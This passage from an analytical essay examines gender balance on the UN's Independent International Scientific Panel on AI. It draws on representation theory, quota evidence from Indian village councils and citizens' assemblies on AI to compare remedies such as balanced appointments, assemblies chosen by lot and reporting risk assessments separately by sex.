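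Mansbridge also distinguished between voting and discussion. If a body settles conflicts of interest by voting, a group needs seats in proportion to its numbers. If members are trying to understand a problem together, a few people may be enough to raise a point. But there should be enough of them to cover the range of views within the group and to take part wherever the work happens. The UN panel's first report covers seven domains. If each member had worked on one domain, the average number of women per domain would have been:

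with 19 women: 19 / 7 ≈ 2.7

with 5 women: 5 / 7 ≈ 0.7

With only five women, there would have been no woman in at least two of the domains. Avoiding such gaps is a better argument for gender balance than changing the range of opinion, because balance would be expected to add less than one sceptic to a panel of 12 experts.

Anne Phillips (1995) made the related argument in *The Politics of Presence* that it matters who puts political ideas forward, as well as what the ideas are. Voters can only choose among ideas already on the agenda, and people who were absent when it was set may find that none of the options addresses their problem. Phillips also argued from fairness. If women and men have equal talent and equal rights, men's near-monopoly on public office suggests that something is keeping women out, and this is unjust whatever women would do in office.

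### The problem of elite women

One objection is that a woman who reaches a UN panel may have little in common with most women. Pew's surveys on AI support this. Female experts were much more optimistic about AI's effect on the country than women in the general public, and that gap was larger than the one between women in the general public and the average man.

Suzanne Dovi (2002) responded to this problem in *Preferable Descriptive Representatives*, arguing that some women represent women better than others and that the best candidates have strong mutual ties with the group's worse-off members. For an AI panel, this might mean choosing a researcher who works with clerical unions or with victims of sexual deepfakes. The UN resolution contains no such criterion. Members also serve as individuals, so women who feel badly represented have no way to instruct or remove them.

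Phillips accepted that electing more women does not guarantee better policy for women, and compared it to a shot in the dark that is still more likely to hit its target than one fired by men alone. The objection does not defeat the argument from fairness either, because nobody asks male experts to prove that they think like the average man before they take a seat.

### What women leaders did in Indian villages

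The best-known evidence that women in office change decisions comes from India. A 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council leaderships for women, and officials chose the councils effectively by lottery. *Women as Policy Makers* (Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo, 2004) used this to compare 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. Because chance decided which councils had to have a woman leader, the results cannot be explained simply by villages that favour women's interests being more willing to elect women.

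The researchers used the requests villagers had brought to their councils to learn what women and men wanted. In both states, women asked for drinking water more often than men did. In West Bengal women also often asked for better roads, but in Rajasthan roads mattered more to men.

Spending followed the same pattern. In West Bengal, villages under a woman leader had about 24 new or repaired drinking-water facilities, compared with 15 in other villages. In Rajasthan the figures were about 7 and 5. Roads were in better condition under women leaders in West Bengal but slightly worse in Rajasthan. Women leaders thus favoured the projects that local women had asked for, which varied from place to place. A change in priorities can also leave some people worse off, as the results for roads in Rajasthan show.

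These women were less elite than the members of the UN panel. On average they had less education and less political experience than male leaders, and many observers had expected their husbands to make the decisions. They still changed spending, which suggests that a quota can work even when the people it brings in start with less influence.

The result may not carry over to an expert panel, for three reasons. The village leaders controlled a budget, while the UN panel can only write reports. The study measured the effect of having a woman in charge, not of giving women half the seats. And the village leaders lived among the women who needed the water, while a professor of computer science may never meet a payroll clerk whose job AI threatens. The study shows that leaders' gender can affect priorities, so the closest equivalent at the UN is probably the choice of topics for reports and briefs.

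Numbers alone may not give women equal influence in the discussion. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) assigned people to groups of five with different numbers of women and had them discuss how to redistribute income. Some groups decided by majority vote and others had to agree unanimously. Women spoke much less than their share when they were outnumbered in groups that decided by majority vote. The inequality disappeared when women were the majority in those groups, or when they were few but the decision had to be unanimous. A body with few women should therefore avoid settling disagreements by majority vote.

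### What the balanced panel wrote

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states in the executive summary of its first report that sexual abuse involving deepfakes disproportionately harms women and children. Later passages cover bias against women and the use of AI to spread misogyny. The report also lists seven areas in which the evidence is too weak for confident conclusions, but none of them concerns differences between women and men.

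This cannot show what difference the women on the panel made, because there is no second panel with fewer women to compare it with. A mostly male panel would probably have mentioned deepfakes too, since the Grok case had been in the news for months. Individual expertise may matter as much as gender. The report discusses abuse of women journalists and children's rights. Ressa has faced intense online abuse as a journalist, and another member, Sonia Livingstone, is a leading researcher on children's lives online.

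Gender balance did not ensure accuracy on women's issues, either. The report states that 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women. That figure probably comes from counts of pornographic deepfakes. It does not hold for all deepfakes, since fraudsters and propagandists also imitate men. Even among the people Grok showed in minimal clothing, only about 81% presented as women.

Readers also cannot tell whether the women and men on the panel disagreed about how serious the risks are, because the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point.

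### Remedy 1: balanced appointments

A gender rule for appointments mainly serves input legitimacy, which comes from who took part. The rule is inexpensive, and compliance is easy to check, especially if the rule sets a number. It can fail because it changes the members' gender but not their profession, income or education, and because officials may appoint only women who already agree with them.

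Critics of quotas also fear that they lower the standard of the members. With so many applicants, this seems unlikely at the UN. Suppose that only 12% of the 2,600 applicants were women:

0.12 × 2,600 = 312 women for 19 seats

One in 16 of these women would have won a seat, so the UN could still have been highly selective. But only one in 109 men would have, and some of the rejected men might call that difference unfair. The true share of women among the applicants was probably higher, which would make the difference smaller. For a specialised committee with 30 candidates, the trade-off could be much harder.

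### Remedy 2: citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. In November 2025, the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss federal university of technology, held a four-day assembly with the University of Geneva. Like the UN panel, it had 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, but only 37.5% of them had a university-level degree.

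The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers chose members. They invited 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland to fill in a survey. They then drew members from those who volunteered, giving some a higher chance than others so that the group would resemble the population.

| Group | People | With a university-level degree | On the political right |
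|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Volunteered for the assembly | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

Volunteers were more educated and less right-leaning than the other people who answered. The weighted draw corrected the difference in education and part of the difference in politics. It could not correct for traits the organisers had not measured. Volunteers may have differed in those too, since only 2.5% of the people the organisers wrote to had volunteered to spend two weekends talking about AI.

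The members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, secure funding for research, support for people who have to change careers, labels for work made by humans and stronger action against cybercrime. They also wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. Work became one of their five main issues, which would have been hard to predict from the survey, where supporting workers received only 9% of the choices for political priorities.

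A group of 19 women and 21 men is too small to show whether discussion brings their views closer together, because the margin of error on a gap between them is about 31 percentage points.

Larger forums are possible, but their sponsors may narrow the question. In October 2023, Meta brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that views of AI became more positive in all four countries. The share of participants who thought that AI has a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. People who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious at first than those who had, but the two groups' views tended to converge.

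Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative. Half of them were women, but 59.5% of the Americans had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Almost ten months later, in August 2024, Pew found that only 33% of American adults had used one. The forum therefore probably included too few people who avoid AI, a group with more women than men. The 38 proposals also concerned how AI should deal with its users, including whether a chatbot should be allowed to act as a romantic partner, not whether companies should slow its development.

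Citizens' assemblies serve input legitimacy better than a balanced expert panel, because ordinary people have a chance of taking part. They also serve throughput legitimacy, which comes from how a body reaches its decisions, if organisers publish the briefing materials and hear experts who disagree. Their usual failure is that nobody has to act on the result. The Swiss members could only hope that politicians would take up their proposals. Snohomish County in the United States did slightly better, although its council could still reject an AI assembly's proposals. The council promised in advance to receive the proposals and respond to them, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

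Some scholars want assemblies with a more permanent or wider role. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a standing assembly in Britain. Landemore (2026) argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* for a global assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, that could slow the development of dangerous systems. An assembly with that much influence would need a far more reliable way to select members than sending letters that 97.5% of recipients ignore or decline.

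### Remedy 3: reporting assessments by sex

A body could also publish women's and men's assessments of each risk separately. This would mainly serve throughput legitimacy, because readers could see disagreements that a consensus text hides. It would also answer Britain's request that the UN panel explain how it manages differences of opinion.

Small panels make such figures hard to interpret. If readers treated the UN panel's members as a sample of experts, the margin of error on the standardized difference (d) between the women and the men would be about:

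1.96 × √(1/19 + 1/21) ≈ 0.62

A gap as large as the one between male and female experts in Pew's survey (d of about 0.7 for optimism) would be just detectable. The typical gap among the public, a d of 0.2, would be too small to detect, since a survey would need about 400 women and 400 men to have a good chance of finding it. In a working group with two or three women, publishing their average would also nearly reveal each woman's rating, which might discourage them from giving an unpopular one.

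Even if the gap is reliable, governments still have to decide how to respond to it. When women rate a risk higher than men do, officials may look for a harm that men have overlooked or dismiss the women's ratings as anxiety. This is the old dispute over whether to correct public fears or learn from them. Publishing the reasons for each rating, and the spread of ratings as well as the averages, would make it harder to dismiss either group's ratings.

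Another version of this remedy would break down harms by sex, rather than opinions. Regulators could require a company to state how many women and men its product affects, and how. A count in the first days of the women and men shown in Grok's images would have made clear whom the feature was hurting. Such counts are useful whoever sits on a panel, but most governments leave gender out of their AI plans. Of 138 countries assessed, 24 mention gender in a national AI strategy and 18 have substantial provisions on it, according to *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, an article from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC).

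### Combining the remedies

These remedies suit different stages of a panel's work. Choosing which risks to study depends largely on values, so there is a good case for involving a citizens' assembly. Judging the evidence requires expertise, and a gender-balanced panel is less likely than a mostly male one to miss something that women in the field know. Once the panel has reached its conclusions, separate figures for women and men can show where they disagreed.

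The UN panel could try this without a new mandate, since the resolution lets it choose topics for briefs and consult outside experts informally. In November it published a brief on what countries need to benefit from AI, as UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes. Its next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. An assembly could propose a topic for a later brief at modest cost, but it would need funding, and the panel already depends on voluntary donations.

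None of this would secure output legitimacy, which comes from results. The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, and it cannot itself remove a deepfake or save a clerk's job. Governments would have to act on its findings, and the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, voted against the panel's appointment.
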